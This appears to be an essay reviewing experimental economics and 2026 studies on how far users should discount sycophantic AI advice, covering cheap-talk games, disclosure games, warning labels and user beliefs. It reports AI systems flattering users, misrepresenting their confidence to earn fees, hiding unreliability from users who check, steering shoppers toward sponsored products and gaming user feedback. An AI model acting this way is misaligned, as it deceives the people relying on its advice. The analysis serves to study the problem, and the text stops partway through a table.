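Lafky and colleagues looked for a preference for honesty in two ways. The same people also reported private information in a task with no other player to outwit, where only a dislike of lying could keep them honest. Honesty in that task poorly predicted honesty in the game. The researchers also told players whether each round would count toward their opponent's pay. If concern for the opponent had kept senders honest, they should have behaved differently in the rounds that counted, but there was no evidence that they did.

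To see how players reasoned, the researchers put them in teams of two and had teammates exchange opinions about how to play. Most truthful messages were the sender's best move, given what the sender expected the receiver to do. These expectations varied widely and seldom matched the equilibrium. Receivers' expectations matched it more often, but in no more than half of cases.

A truthful message can be strategic. Lafky and colleagues cite a study by Sutter (2009) in which a significant share of senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it. The results support using levels of reasoning to describe these games, but they don't rule out a dislike of lying in other settings.

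### Advice in ordinary language

Choosing a number from a list is not much like asking for advice, and it might encourage exaggeration because the sender can't easily be vague. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this with 74 people, mostly students in Pittsburgh. The sender saw a target between −100 and 100 and wanted the receiver to choose a number either 40 or 80 higher. Some senders picked a number on a slider, and others could type whatever they liked.

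Some senders typed messages that they could not have sent with a slider. One wrote, "Your target is 75, but can you put 90 cause I'm honest, pleaseeee". About 72 percent of the typed messages gave a specific number, and 11 percent contained nothing relevant. Senders appealed to fairness in 16 percent of messages and to their own honesty in 11 percent.

Overcommunication grew when people could write freely instead of using a slider, although Minozzi and Woon had expected it to shrink. The correlation between the target and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with typed messages and 0.47 with the slider. With a gap of 80, receivers should in theory have ignored the messages and chosen 0. Typed messages moved their choices about 13 points further from 0 than slider messages did.

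Ordinary language didn't necessarily make receivers more gullible. Typed messages deserved more trust because the numbers in them, when they included any, were closer to the truth than the numbers on the slider. But senders gained more from the change than receivers did. With a gap of 80, typed messages raised senders' earnings by about $1.16 and receivers' by only $0.14, and the receivers' increase could be due to chance.

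Minozzi and Woon take their results as further evidence for limited reasoning, because a preference for honesty should have the same effect however people communicate. That argument is fairly weak, since typing a lie in one's own words may feel worse than moving a slider to the wrong place. Their experiment shows that people still overcommunicate when they use ordinary language, but it doesn't show whether they reason more or less deeply, because Minozzi and Woon did not estimate levels.

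### Facts that an adviser can withhold but not fake

An assistant can also slant its advice by choosing which true facts to mention. Economists study this with disclosure games, in which the sender can leave information out but can't lie.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) uses a simple game in which a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. The receiver tries to guess the number, and the sender wants the guess to be as high as possible.

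If everyone reasons far enough, a sender can't hide a number by staying silent. A sender with a 5 will report it, so a receiver who hears nothing can rule out 5. A sender with a 4 then does better by reporting it too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then to 2, until silence can only mean 1. Economists call this unraveling.

Unraveling was incomplete in the experiment. Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, summarize the figures from an earlier version of the paper. Senders reported a 4 or a 5 about 95 percent of the time and a 3 more than 80 percent of the time, but a 2 only 43 percent of the time. If they never reported a 1, the average unreported number would have been at most about 1.7.

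A sender with a 2 gains from silence only if the receiver guesses higher than 2. Jin and colleagues asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and the answers were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders understood this and took advantage of it.

Li and Schipper's own experiment seems to show much deeper reasoning. Its 372 players bought and sold a good with a quality from 1 to 4. The seller could name any set of qualities that included the true one. If the quality was 2, for example, she could say "2", "2 or 3" or "1, 2, 3 or 4". The buyer did best by buying a number of units equal to the quality, while the seller wanted to sell as many as possible. If information unravels, the buyer assumes the lowest quality the seller named.

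In the group that played this game for all 30 rounds, information unraveled 76 percent of the time, compared with the 12 percent expected if both players chose at random. Li and Schipper classified 62 percent of the buyers as level 7 or higher. By comparison, few people get past level 2 in the guessing game.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how Li and Schipper count levels. They make no assumption about how a level 0 player behaves, and they count buyers' and sellers' steps together. A buyer's predicted choices change only at levels 1, 3, 5 and 7, so level 7 is the buyer's fourth step. They note that if level 0 sellers simply disclosed the true quality, information would unravel at level 1. The same purchase can therefore count as level 1 or level 7, depending on how the levels are defined.

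Their method can also overstate how deeply players reason, because it assigns each player the highest level that fits her behavior. A buyer who learns that the quality is exactly 4 and buys 4 units has behaved as a level 7 buyer would, although she had nothing to work out. To be assigned a level for the whole experiment, a player had to fit it in about 87 percent of rounds, but many of those rounds may have been easy.

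Buyers' responses to vague messages are more informative about how deeply they reason. When the message was precise, buyers made the choice predicted for the highest level up to 99 percent of the time. That share fell as sellers mentioned more qualities, to as low as 59 percent. So for the hardest messages, about four in ten choices were not the ones a fully skeptical buyer would make, which is much closer to what Jin and colleagues found.

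Buyers can also reach the right answer without a long chain of reasoning. "Assume the worst that the seller hasn't ruled out" is an easy rule, and anyone who follows it looks like a level 7 player. Li and Schipper's sellers had to name the worst quality they weren't ruling out, which may have prompted buyers to use the rule, whereas a silent sender in Jin and colleagues' game didn't name any quality.

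Li and Schipper's buyers also got feedback after every round. They saw their own earnings and could work out the true quality from the payoff table, because each quality led to different earnings for any given purchase. Unraveling rose from 68 percent in the first 15 rounds to 84 percent in the last 15.

Players' reasoning ability made a small difference. One more correct answer on a 30-question test of visual puzzles raised a buyer's chance of being at the highest level by 1.3 percentage points. This figure may understate the effect, since the test was unpaid and some people clicked through it in seconds.

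A third experiment gives results between these two. Li and Schipper report that Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2017) studied workers who could pay to reveal how productive they were. They classified 30 percent of players as naive and 25 percent as level 4 or higher, with levels 2 and 3 the most common. But the workers were the senders, so the figures don't directly measure how receivers treat silence.

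Disclosure games therefore give no good reason to think that people reason seven levels deep about selected facts. Most people seem at least somewhat suspicious of missing information, but a large minority aren't suspicious enough, especially without feedback.

### From human advisers to AI assistants

A person's level of reasoning can change with the kind of game. Li and Schipper cite Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), who had the same people play several games. The players' levels were fairly consistent within a family of similar games but showed no correlation between different families. Someone's score in the guessing game may therefore be a poor guide to how they treat advice. The advice games should be a better guide because they are more similar to using an assistant, but nobody knows whether they are similar enough.

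Li and Schipper found that people don't always apply what they learn in one game to a closely related one. One group played 15 rounds of a version with two qualities before playing the version with four. Information then unraveled 69 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent among people who were new to the four-quality game. Similarly, a user who has learned to distrust online reviews may not apply that suspicion to a chatbot.

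The largest difference from real life is that laboratory players know the adviser's payoffs. Users have to guess whether an assistant has anything like a motive, how strong it is and which way it biases the advice. The adviser in the laboratory always wants a higher number, but a sycophantic assistant pushes each user toward her own opinion, so to correct for it she has to move away from what she already finds convincing.

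Users also don't know what an assistant could have told them. Li and Schipper describe a market study by King and Wallin (1991) in which sellers eventually disclosed everything, except when buyers did not know what sellers could disclose or when sellers had many ways to disclose it. Both exceptions apply to an assistant. A user who has never heard of the studies comparing fasting with ordinary dieting can't wonder why the assistant left them out.

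Understanding an adviser's motive may not be enough either. In another experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, which Li and Schipper also describe, senders had to disclose their information but could make the report as complicated as they liked. Receivers understood why senders chose complicated reports but still lost out, apparently because they were too confident that they could read them correctly. Someone who knows that an assistant flatters people could make the same mistake with a long, detailed answer.

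People may also reason differently when the adviser is a machine. A user who considers the assistant very clever might look harder for tricks, while one who thinks of it as a reference book with no interest in her decision may not look for any. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of human and AI labels does not establish how people would play an advice game against a language model, because their participants did not know what the adviser stood to gain.

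### A range for users' depth of reasoning

Between 9 and 28 percent of Cai and Wang's receivers were at level 0, depending on how one counts the unclassified players. If levels follow the Poisson distribution in Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model, 28 percent at level 0 implies an average of 1.3 steps, and 9 percent implies 2.4. The estimate of 2.4 is probably too high, because some people who always chose 5 may have been ignoring the messages rather than thinking two steps ahead. An average of one to two steps is a reasonable estimate for people who know that an adviser wants to mislead them and by how much.

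The average for users of AI assistants is probably lower, because some of them never suspect a motive and so take no steps. If, for illustration, half of users took no steps and the rest reasoned like Cai and Wang's receivers, the average would be between 0.6 and 1.2 steps.

Ordinary users plausibly reason between about half a step and one and a half steps on average, and the true average is more likely to be below one than above it. At that average, many people would take the advice at face value, many others would make one correction, and a minority would think further. This range is a judgment rather than a statistical estimate. The greatest uncertainty is how many users suspect a motive at all, which games that announce the adviser's motive can't measure.

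## When one step of discounting is enough

Users who take about one step of reasoning may need no more. Whether they do depends on the assistant, and above all on whether its slant changes in response to what users do.

### A slant that stays the same

If an assistant shifts every answer by the same amount, one step is exactly right. In the model by Conlon and Schwardmann, the user subtracts the slant she expects, b, and gives the corrected advice a weight of w in her decision. Compared with the choice she would have made after impartial advice, she is off by

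error = w(β − b)

where β is the true slant. A positive error takes her too far toward her own leaning, and a negative one takes her too far against it. A credulous user (b = 0) errs by wβ and a discounting user (b = β) doesn't err at all. An anticipating user (b = 2β) errs by −wβ, which is as bad as not discounting.

Discounting makes the user's estimate less accurate when the assistant is more honest than she thinks. Suppose she gives advice a weight of 0.5 and expects a slant of 0.5, but the company has retrained the assistant and the slant is now zero. She starts at 1, and the assistant truthfully tells her 0. She should settle at 0.5, as a credulous user would. Instead she reads the 0 as −0.5 and settles at 0.25, which is 0.25 too far against her own leaning.

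The formula also implies that discounting leaves the user closer to the right choice than credulity does as long as the slant she expects is less than twice the true one. Someone who expects 0.5 therefore gains from discounting only if the true slant is above 0.25. The true slant varies between assistants. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their baseline chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, so a user who had learned to expect that much slant would subtract too much from any model less sycophantic than average.

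Some models may lean against their users. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how tag questions such as "right?" affect 106 language models, describes earlier work by Braun, who rephrased classification questions so that the model had to agree or disagree, and found a bias toward "no". The bias may have been toward the word itself, but if an assistant did lean against its users, those who discounted its advice for a slant toward them would increase the error.

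Treating the slant as constant is also a simplification. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested models on 500 medical questions and found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. In multi-turn conversations, the odds of a sycophantic answer were about 16 times as high for a question especially prone to sycophancy as for an average question, and 5.6 times as high for an especially prone model as for an average model. In single-turn conversations, the ratios were 67 for questions and 3.2 for models. Questions about epidemiology and risk factors drew sycophantic answers 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.5 percent for the other categories.

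A user who knows only the average will therefore correct almost every answer by the wrong amount. Conlon and Schwardmann's model shows what this costs. The right weight for advice is

w = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_a² + σ_β²)

where σ_u² is the variance of the user's own estimate, σ_a² is the variance of the error in the assistant's evidence, and σ_β² is the variance of the slant. Suppose the first two are both 1. With a constant slant, w is 1/2, and the advice removes half of the variance in her estimate. If the slant also has a variance of 1, w falls to 1/3, and the advice removes only a third. She is still unbiased on average, but she has learned less. A second step of reasoning would not help, because she already understands the motive. What she lacks is a way to tell which answers it has affected.

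### An assistant that allows for discounting

A second step of discounting becomes useful if training optimized the assistant for what users end up believing rather than for what it tells them. Cai and Wang's number game shows how this works in the version where the sender wants the receiver to choose a number that is 4 higher than the true one.

| Sender | Message if the number is 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
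|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, tells the truth | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Level 1, expects belief | 5 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Level 2, expects discounting | 7 or 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The level 1 sender adds 4 but can't go above 9. A discounting receiver therefore answers a 5 with 1, a 7 with 3 and a 9 with 7.

The level 2 sender expects these answers. If the number is 3, the sender wants the receiver to choose 7 and can get this by saying 9. If the number is 5 or more, the sender would like an even higher choice, but 7 is the highest available, so the sender again says 9. The best message is in doubt only when the number is 1. The sender then wants a choice of 5, but a message of 7 would produce 3 and a message of 9 would produce 7, so both miss by 2. Cai and Wang assume that the sender picks 9. The sender therefore says 9 whatever the number is, and an anticipating receiver ignores the message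 and chooses 5.

The next table, calculated from these rules, shows how far each receiver's choice would be from the true number on average.

| | Credulous receiver | Discounting receiver | Anticipating receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 sender | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Level 1 sender | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Level 2 sender | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The receiver does best against each sender when she reasons one step further than that sender assumes. But her lowest possible average error rises from 0 to 0.8 to 2.4, because each further step by the sender leaves less information in the messages. The anticipating receiver has an average error of 2.4 against every sender, the same as she would have with no adviser. She is protected from the level 2 sender, but she also learns nothing from an honest one. If the level 2 sender broke the tie the other way and said 7 when the number was 1, a receiver who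 knew this could reduce her average error to 1.6, which is still twice the 0.8 she could achieve against the level 1 sender.

The information is lost because the scale has a maximum. In the fasting example, if the assistant added 4 points instead of 2 and the scale had room, a user who anticipated this could subtract 4 and recover the impartial rating. Ordinary advice has a maximum too, since an assistant that calls every business plan excellent has no stronger word for a plan that really is excellent.

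*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) works out a smoother version. Its adviser is a professional or a company system, and the AI assistant is a rival source that the client may consult. Suppose a client gives equal weight to the advice and to her own starting figure of 4. An adviser who predicts this and wants her to end at 6 will say 8, so her caution makes no difference to where she ends.

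An adviser can't fully offset a correction that may or may not happen. Suppose the client has a 50 percent chance of also asking her assistant, whose answer of 4 would then receive half of the total weight. The adviser's best advice rises to 8.8, but the client ends at 6.4 if she doesn't ask and 5.2 if she does, so the adviser misses the target either way. A user who sometimes consults a second source is therefore harder to steer than one who always makes the same correction. Being steered isn't always harmful, though. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment with 69 people, advice designed to offset the AI's error made the participants' final forecasts more accurate on average.

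### Whether training on ratings produces such an assistant

Training on ratings could produce a level 2 assistant even if the assistant does no planning, because training makes highly rated answers more likely. In the example of the hopeful user who asks about fasting, the people who rate answers might share her hopes and subtract 2 points from whatever they read. An answer of 6 would then leave them at 4, and an answer of 8 would leave them at 6. If they give higher ratings to the answer that leaves them more hopeful, training will favor the 8.

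The assistant would then be one step ahead of its raters. Credulous raters would produce a level 1 assistant, so users would need only one step of discounting. Users would need two steps if the raters discounted once, because the assistant would then be level 2. If users and raters reasoned equally deeply, users would always be one step short.

This argument assumes that ratings depend on what people believe after correcting the advice. But people usually click thumbs-up right after reading a reply, and they may be rewarding its warmth or clarity. Someone who discounts flattery but enjoys it would reward ordinary flattery, so the assistant would have no reason to add more. Cheng and Reshidi cite Williams and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models trained on users' reactions learn to game that feedback, but this does not require a second step.

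Conlon and Schwardmann's results are also evidence against an escalating slant. Users who subtracted only the usual amount should have liked the more sycophantic chatbot, because its advice still favored them after that correction. But participants rated it slightly lower than the baseline. At least for short economic decisions, users' ratings did not reward the extra slant that would turn a level 1 assistant into a level 2 one. A more direct test would train one copy of a model on ratings from credulous people and another on ratings from people who discount, then compare their slants.

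### How users' checking shapes the answers

Users can also influence an assistant by choosing which answers to check. In a model published in December 2026, Cheng and Reshidi consider a company whose assistant is less reliable on some topic than the company's advertising suggests. The company wants to hide this. During training, it sets how the assistant will answer, and agreement itself earns no reward.

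In the main numerical example, a model as reliable as advertised would move 97 percent of the way from the user's view to what its evidence suggests. The actual model is less reliable, so its honest answer moves only 30 percent of the way. If the evidence suggests a value 10 points from the user's view, the honest answer is 3 points away, while a model as reliable as advertised would give an answer 9.7 points away. Bold answers therefore suggest a reliable model, which gives the company a reason to make its less reliable model answer boldly.

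If users check every answer with the same probability, the best policy stretches all answers by the same factor. The table applies Cheng and Reshidi's formulas to this example.

| Share of answers checked | Stretch | What an honest 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 5.4 |
| One quarter | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| All | 1.06 | 3.2 |

Checking reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it, because even a slight exaggeration makes the answers look bolder, while the penalty when a check exposes it grows with the square of the exaggeration and is negligible when the exaggeration is small. A user who assumed sycophancy here would only increase the error.

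Sycophancy appears when users check surprising answers more often. Even a weak model's honest answers tend to be farther from the truth than those of a model as good as advertised, so checks tend to damage the company's reputation. The company can avoid some of these checks by moving answers closer to the user's view.

An example with invented numbers shows why some shading lowers the company's expected loss. It uses the version of the model in which the advertised reliability is nearly perfect, so the expected loss is the chance of a check times the average squared error the check would reveal. Suppose the honest answer is 3 points from the user's view and has an average squared error of 4. Users check 20 percent of answers that match their view, and this rate rises by 10 percentage points for each point of distance between the answer and their view.

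| Answer's distance from the user's view | Chance of a check | Average squared error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 50% | 4 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 45% | 4.25 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 40% | 5 | 2.00 |

The company does best by moving the answer about half a point toward the user. In Cheng and Reshidi's own example, users almost never check answers that match their views and check about a quarter of very surprising ones. The best policy is then sycophantic for about 85 percent of the model's assessments and exaggerates the rest.

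One step of reasoning is still enough in principle, because a user who knew the policy could reverse it. She would have to pull the boldest answers back toward her own view and push the others away from it, rather than subtract a fixed amount, and the dividing line would depend on the topic. In the model, sycophancy fades both where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised and where it has almost no information. Cheng and Reshidi offer this as an explanation for differences between topics, such as Çelebi and colleagues' (2026) finding that models agree with a self-described expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics.

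A user who checks answers at random will catch more of the assistant's errors, but the assistant will still be shaped by everyone else's habits, because the company designs its policy for users in general. Checking surprising answers can also be sensible. Cheng and Reshidi mention a user who takes the blame for a mistake only if the assistant's answer led her to depart from the status quo. She has good reason to check answers that contradict what she already thought.

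The model is also a limited guide to real assistants. It assumes that users know the company's policy, that they learn the exact truth whenever they check, and that the company trains the assistant to protect its reputation for reliability. The paper doesn't test whether any company trains its assistant this way.

### Understanding the reports but misjudging the assistant

Users can understand exactly how an assistant slants its reports and still do worse than someone who believes them. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows this for a user who must decide whether to do a task herself or pay an AI agent to do it. The agent privately knows whether it is likely to succeed, and it reports either high or low confidence. Some agents are honest, while others are strategic and care only about their fees, which they earn whether or not they succeed. This slant flatters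 the agent rather than the user, so it isn't sycophancy, but the user faces much the same problem.

Honesty can't last in this game, because if the user believed that every agent was honest, she would put a failure down to bad luck, and a strategic agent could bluff without losing her trust.

Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the strategic agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 98 percent of the tasks it was likely to complete and on 56 percent of those it would probably fail. If the two kinds of task are equally common, a task on which this agent reports high confidence has a 64 percent chance of being one it is likely to complete, compared with 100 percent for an honest agent.

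They combined this behavior with simulated users to calculate how much users lose from it. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68 percent of what she would have gained from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew how the agent reported and had accurate beliefs about which agents she might face could recover only 29 percent of that loss. The other 71 percent came from information that the reports no longer contained. One step of reasoning would therefore reduce the loss from 68 percent of the potential gains to about 48 percent, and further steps would recover nothing more.

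The result changes if the user is wrong about how capable the agents are. Arghal and colleagues made every agent strategic and varied the share that were highly capable, while keeping users' beliefs fixed. When fewer than 64 percent were highly capable, the credulous user would have been better off with no agent. When more than 73 percent were, the credulous user did better than the sophisticated user, who understood the reporting but was too skeptical to hire agents worth hiring. This is another case of over-discounting, in which the sophisticated user reasoned correctly about the agents' motives but underestimated their ability.

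In a further test, the language model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 29 percentage points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Inside the game, the difference shrank to 14 points. A user who subtracted the average overconfidence would correct the bias, but she would still find it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones than she would outside the game.

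These results come from simulated users and a model whose prompt stated its incentives. They show that a language model can distort its reports when it has an incentive to, but they don't show how often training gives assistants such an incentive.

### Keeping one's view to oneself

A user may not need to discount at all if the assistant doesn't know what she thinks. In the additive model, the advice is m = s + βd, where s is the assistant's honest estimate and d is the direction of her leaning. If she gives no sign of a leaning, the assistant has nothing to agree with, and its best message is s. She then gets the information without the slant, whatever the size of β.

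She can also ask twice, in separate conversations, once as a believer and once as a skeptic. In the fasting example, the believer gets a rating of 6 and, if the slant is the same size in both directions, the skeptic gets a 2. The impartial rating is the average, 4, and the slant is half the difference, 2. She can work this out without a theory of the assistant's motives. The method can also help when the assistant slants its advice by selecting facts. Someone who read both fasting conversations in Cheng and Reshidi's paper would learn that fasting has benefits and that it seems to work no better than ordinary dieting.

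Withholding an opinion also breaks the feedback in longer conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations in which the user states a view every round and the chatbot supports it. When the chatbot always did this and could invent evidence, half of credulous users became certain of a falsehood. A calculation from the same model gives about 23 percent for users who toss a coin each round to decide which view to state. The figure would be 0.7 percent, the same as with an impartial chatbot, if users stated no view and the chatbot then reported facts at random.

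Experiments on real models support the basic idea. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* reports that Dubois and colleagues found sycophancy rises as the user moves from asking a question to making a statement to expressing a conviction. "Does fasting work?" should therefore get a less slanted answer than "I'm convinced that fasting works."

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to the user's opinion. They asked models to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a negotiation would end a certain way, when the prompt gave no opinion, attributed one to an unnamed third party, or attributed the same one to the user. An opinion can be evidence, so a model that shifts its estimate toward one isn't necessarily sycophantic. But if the model shifts farther when the opinion is the user's than when it is a third party's, the extra shift is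 hard to justify. They found such sycophantic shifts across several models and three kinds of task.

A user who stays silent may also get worse advice. In their comparison, the push toward the user's opinion sometimes made estimates more accurate by accident in models that normally responded too little to evidence. The user may also know something the assistant doesn't. A patient who suspects a drug is making her dizzy should say when the dizziness began and when she started taking the drug. She can leave out her conclusion, but she will get worse advice if she omits the facts behind it.

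The larger difficulty is that people reveal their views without stating them. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy in open-ended advice, gives the example "How do I approach my difficult coworker?" The user states no opinion, but a model can still side with them by accepting that the coworker is difficult. Similarly, people who already have a drug in mind tend to ask about that drug. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examined real conversations about health and found leading questions among users' requests for treatment advice, including requests for inappropriate treatments.

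An assistant can also infer a leaning from other clues. Suppose the clues make it 80 percent likely that the user is hopeful about fasting. The expected value of d is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the additive model's best message is s + 0.6β, so hiding her view removes only 40 percent of the slant. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations in which she praised fasting, it may be certain of her view, and a neutral question will make little difference. Memory would also spoil the method of asking twice, because the assistant would recognize the skeptic as the same person. Both methods therefore work best in a new conversation with memory turned off, though even there her follow-up questions can reveal her view.

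A user who manages to hide her view should stop discounting the assistant's answers. If she asks neutrally and gets an honest answer but still corrects for the usual slant, she makes the same mistake as the user whose assistant had become honest.

### Why the optimistic and pessimistic models disagree

Conlon and Schwardmann's model suggests that users who discount are safe, while the simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest that they remain at risk. Users in both models reason one step, so depth of reasoning can't explain the difference. The models differ in nearly all their other assumptions.

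| | Conlon and Schwardmann | Chandra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the user is judging | A quantity, such as how much to invest | Which of two claims is true |
| How the assistant slants its advice | Moves its estimate toward her leaning | Picks or invents the report that best supports what she just said |
| What she knows about the slant | Its average size | Nothing at first; she considers every rate equally likely |
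| Length | One message | 100 rounds |
| What the model measures | Average gap between people who lean opposite ways | Share of users who ever become 99 percent sure of a falsehood |

The last row accounts for much of the disagreement, because the average outcome can be good even when a few people are seriously harmed. Suppose sycophancy pushed 1 percent of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants 3 standard deviations further in the direction they already leaned and had no effect on anyone else. The gap between the two sides would grow by only 0.06 standard deviations. The margin of error on their estimates was about 0.07, so their experiment could easily have missed it. Similarly, advice can help most people even if the false-certainty rate among discounting users is about 1 percent.

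Knowing the exact slant matters less than one might expect. If Chandra and colleagues' user knew the chatbot's exact rate of sycophancy, the limit of 1 in 99 on her chance of false certainty would hold at every rate instead of only on average, but her risk would not fall to zero. Conlon and Schwardmann's user needs to know only the average slant to be right on average, though the advice she gets in any one conversation can still be off.

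The number of rounds matters more, because errors that cancel out across many users persist within one long conversation. Suppose we extend Conlon and Schwardmann's model to 100 replies, each based on fresh evidence with a standard error of 1. The slant varies between assistants with a standard deviation of 0.5 but stays the same throughout a conversation. The user subtracts the average slant and takes the mean of the replies. If she thinks each reply has its own independent slant, she will expect to be off by about 0.11. Her actual error will typically be about 0.51, nearly five times as large, because all 100 replies share the part of the slant she didn't subtract.

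Her correction is right on average, but she is still far too confident. More replies would barely reduce her error. As long as she keeps the same leaning, she couldn't tell from them whether the evidence is strong or the assistant is unusually sycophantic. She could find out by asking from the opposite side in a new conversation, or by consulting a source that doesn't share the assistant's slant.

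## What users believe about an assistant's motives, and whether warnings help

The discounting users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic and applied that knowledge to every reply. Real users can fall short of this in three ways. The table shows how each failure would affect the hopeful user in the fasting example, whose assistant rates the evidence at 6 when an impartial one would rate it at 4.

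| Failure | Slant she thinks there is | What she subtracts | Her conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the motive | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Knowing it but not applying it | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Applying it by too little | 2 or less | 1 | 5 |

A user who doesn't know the assistant's motive acts the same way as one who knows it but doesn't take it into account, so researchers can't tell them apart without asking what they believe. The difference matters because a warning provides information that only the first user lacks.

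### How users explain sycophancy

Some users know a good deal about an assistant's motives. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, for 73 terms such as "sycophancy", "flattery" and "agreeableness". They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written by 54,014 people in the second half of 2025, and sorted what people wrote about sycophancy into themes.

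Many users had noticed stock praise at the start of replies. Others had tested their assistant. One person building a startup proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Some asked other assistants the same question, and some noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they reframed a question.

The users in the study explained sycophancy in three ways:

- **Training.** Agreement is a by-product of training on human ratings.
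- **A business decision.** The company wants people to keep chatting and subscribing, as social media companies do. One user pointed to instructions that told GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe".
- **Users themselves.** The model mirrors whatever people put into it, or has adapted to a public that likes praise.

All three are level 1 explanations, because in none of them does the assistant adjust for users who discount its advice. But they would lead users to look for the slant in different places. Someone who blames training should expect it on any topic where she has shown an opinion. Someone who blames the business may be suspicious of compliments and offers of further help, but overlook a one-sided choice of facts. Someone who blames users will watch her own wording. One person, for example, had learned to ask for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of mentioning a suspected allergy.

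People who knew about sycophancy did not always correct for it well. One user had learned to skip the compliments and read only what followed. Doing this removes the flattery but not any slant in which facts the assistant includes, like the slant in the two replies about fasting. Another user had been convinced by ChatGPT that a project would succeed, then learned that the praise was unearned, lost all confidence and gave up, still without knowing how good the project really was.

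The study shows that some users know an assistant's motive, but it can't show how many. It misses users who never noticed the flattery, because people don't post complaints about what they took for honest praise. Noshin and colleagues also acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the public. About 0.05 percent of the discussion, or some 70 posts and comments, blamed training on human ratings, but the counts are little help in judging how common each belief is because the search terms included everyday words such as "letter" and "press".

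Some evidence suggests that people often miss a motive that nobody points out. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 participants in which chatbots steered shoppers toward sponsored products, and few shoppers noticed. This is a clear case of people not knowing the motive, though a hidden sponsor is harder to guess than a habit of agreeing. Naveed and Fain's results also suggest that users can't easily judge how much an assistant will give in to pressure. In a test where a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, their strongly sycophantic version was accurate 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the baseline. Yet users' trust in the two did not differ significantly.

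### Agreement that looks like good faith

Users may also notice that an assistant agrees with them and have a higher opinion of it as a result. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Participants knew that the experimenters would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

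Participants rated the AI advisers as more sycophantic than the human ones (by 0.63 standard deviations), but also as more trustworthy (0.92), more rational (0.98) and more convincing (0.91). An analysis of the conversations supported their impression of sycophancy, since 87 percent of the AI advisers affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47 percent of the human advisers.

"Sycophantic" meant something milder here than usual, which explains the apparent paradox. The researchers measured it by asking participants whether the advice matched their initial opinion and whether the adviser had reassured them about their plan. A participant could agree with both statements and still believe that the adviser had honestly reached the same view. Most seem to have believed this, because the more sycophantic an adviser seemed, the less manipulative it tended to seem, with a correlation of about −0.4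 for both human and AI advisers. People noticed the agreement but didn't suspect a motive behind it, so this is again mostly a failure to know the motive.

The experiment also suggests what the assistant might have said to someone without a leaning. When the researchers put the decision directly to the model 20 times, it gave the full £97 to charity every time. In conversations where it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. If the direct answer is the impartial one, the advice was slanted by about £60. That estimate is probably too high, since participants may have given the chatbot good reasons for keeping some of the money. Still, a participant who was told £37 could not have guessed that the same model would have said £97 to someone else.

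Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences could be due to chance. The advice could still have had an effect, because the average could stay the same if the chatbot made generous people more generous and reluctant people more reluctant. Conlon and Schwardmann could check for this because everyone in their experiment stated a leaning first. Here the people who got no advice never stated a leaning, so the same comparison isn't possible.

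### What warning labels change

If users don't know the motive, the obvious remedy is to tell them, and lawmakers have proposed labels that would do so. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran a preregistered test, meaning that they fixed their predictions and analysis in advance. They reused the live conversation about a real conflict from the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but this time the chatbot took the participant's side in every group. The 2,610 participants differed only in the banner that stayed above the chat:

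- **No label.** This was the control group.
- **AI label.** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy label.** The banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Impact label.** This repeated the sycophancy warning and added that such behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each label's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations. The last two rows include 95 percent confidence intervals.

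| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its morals | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
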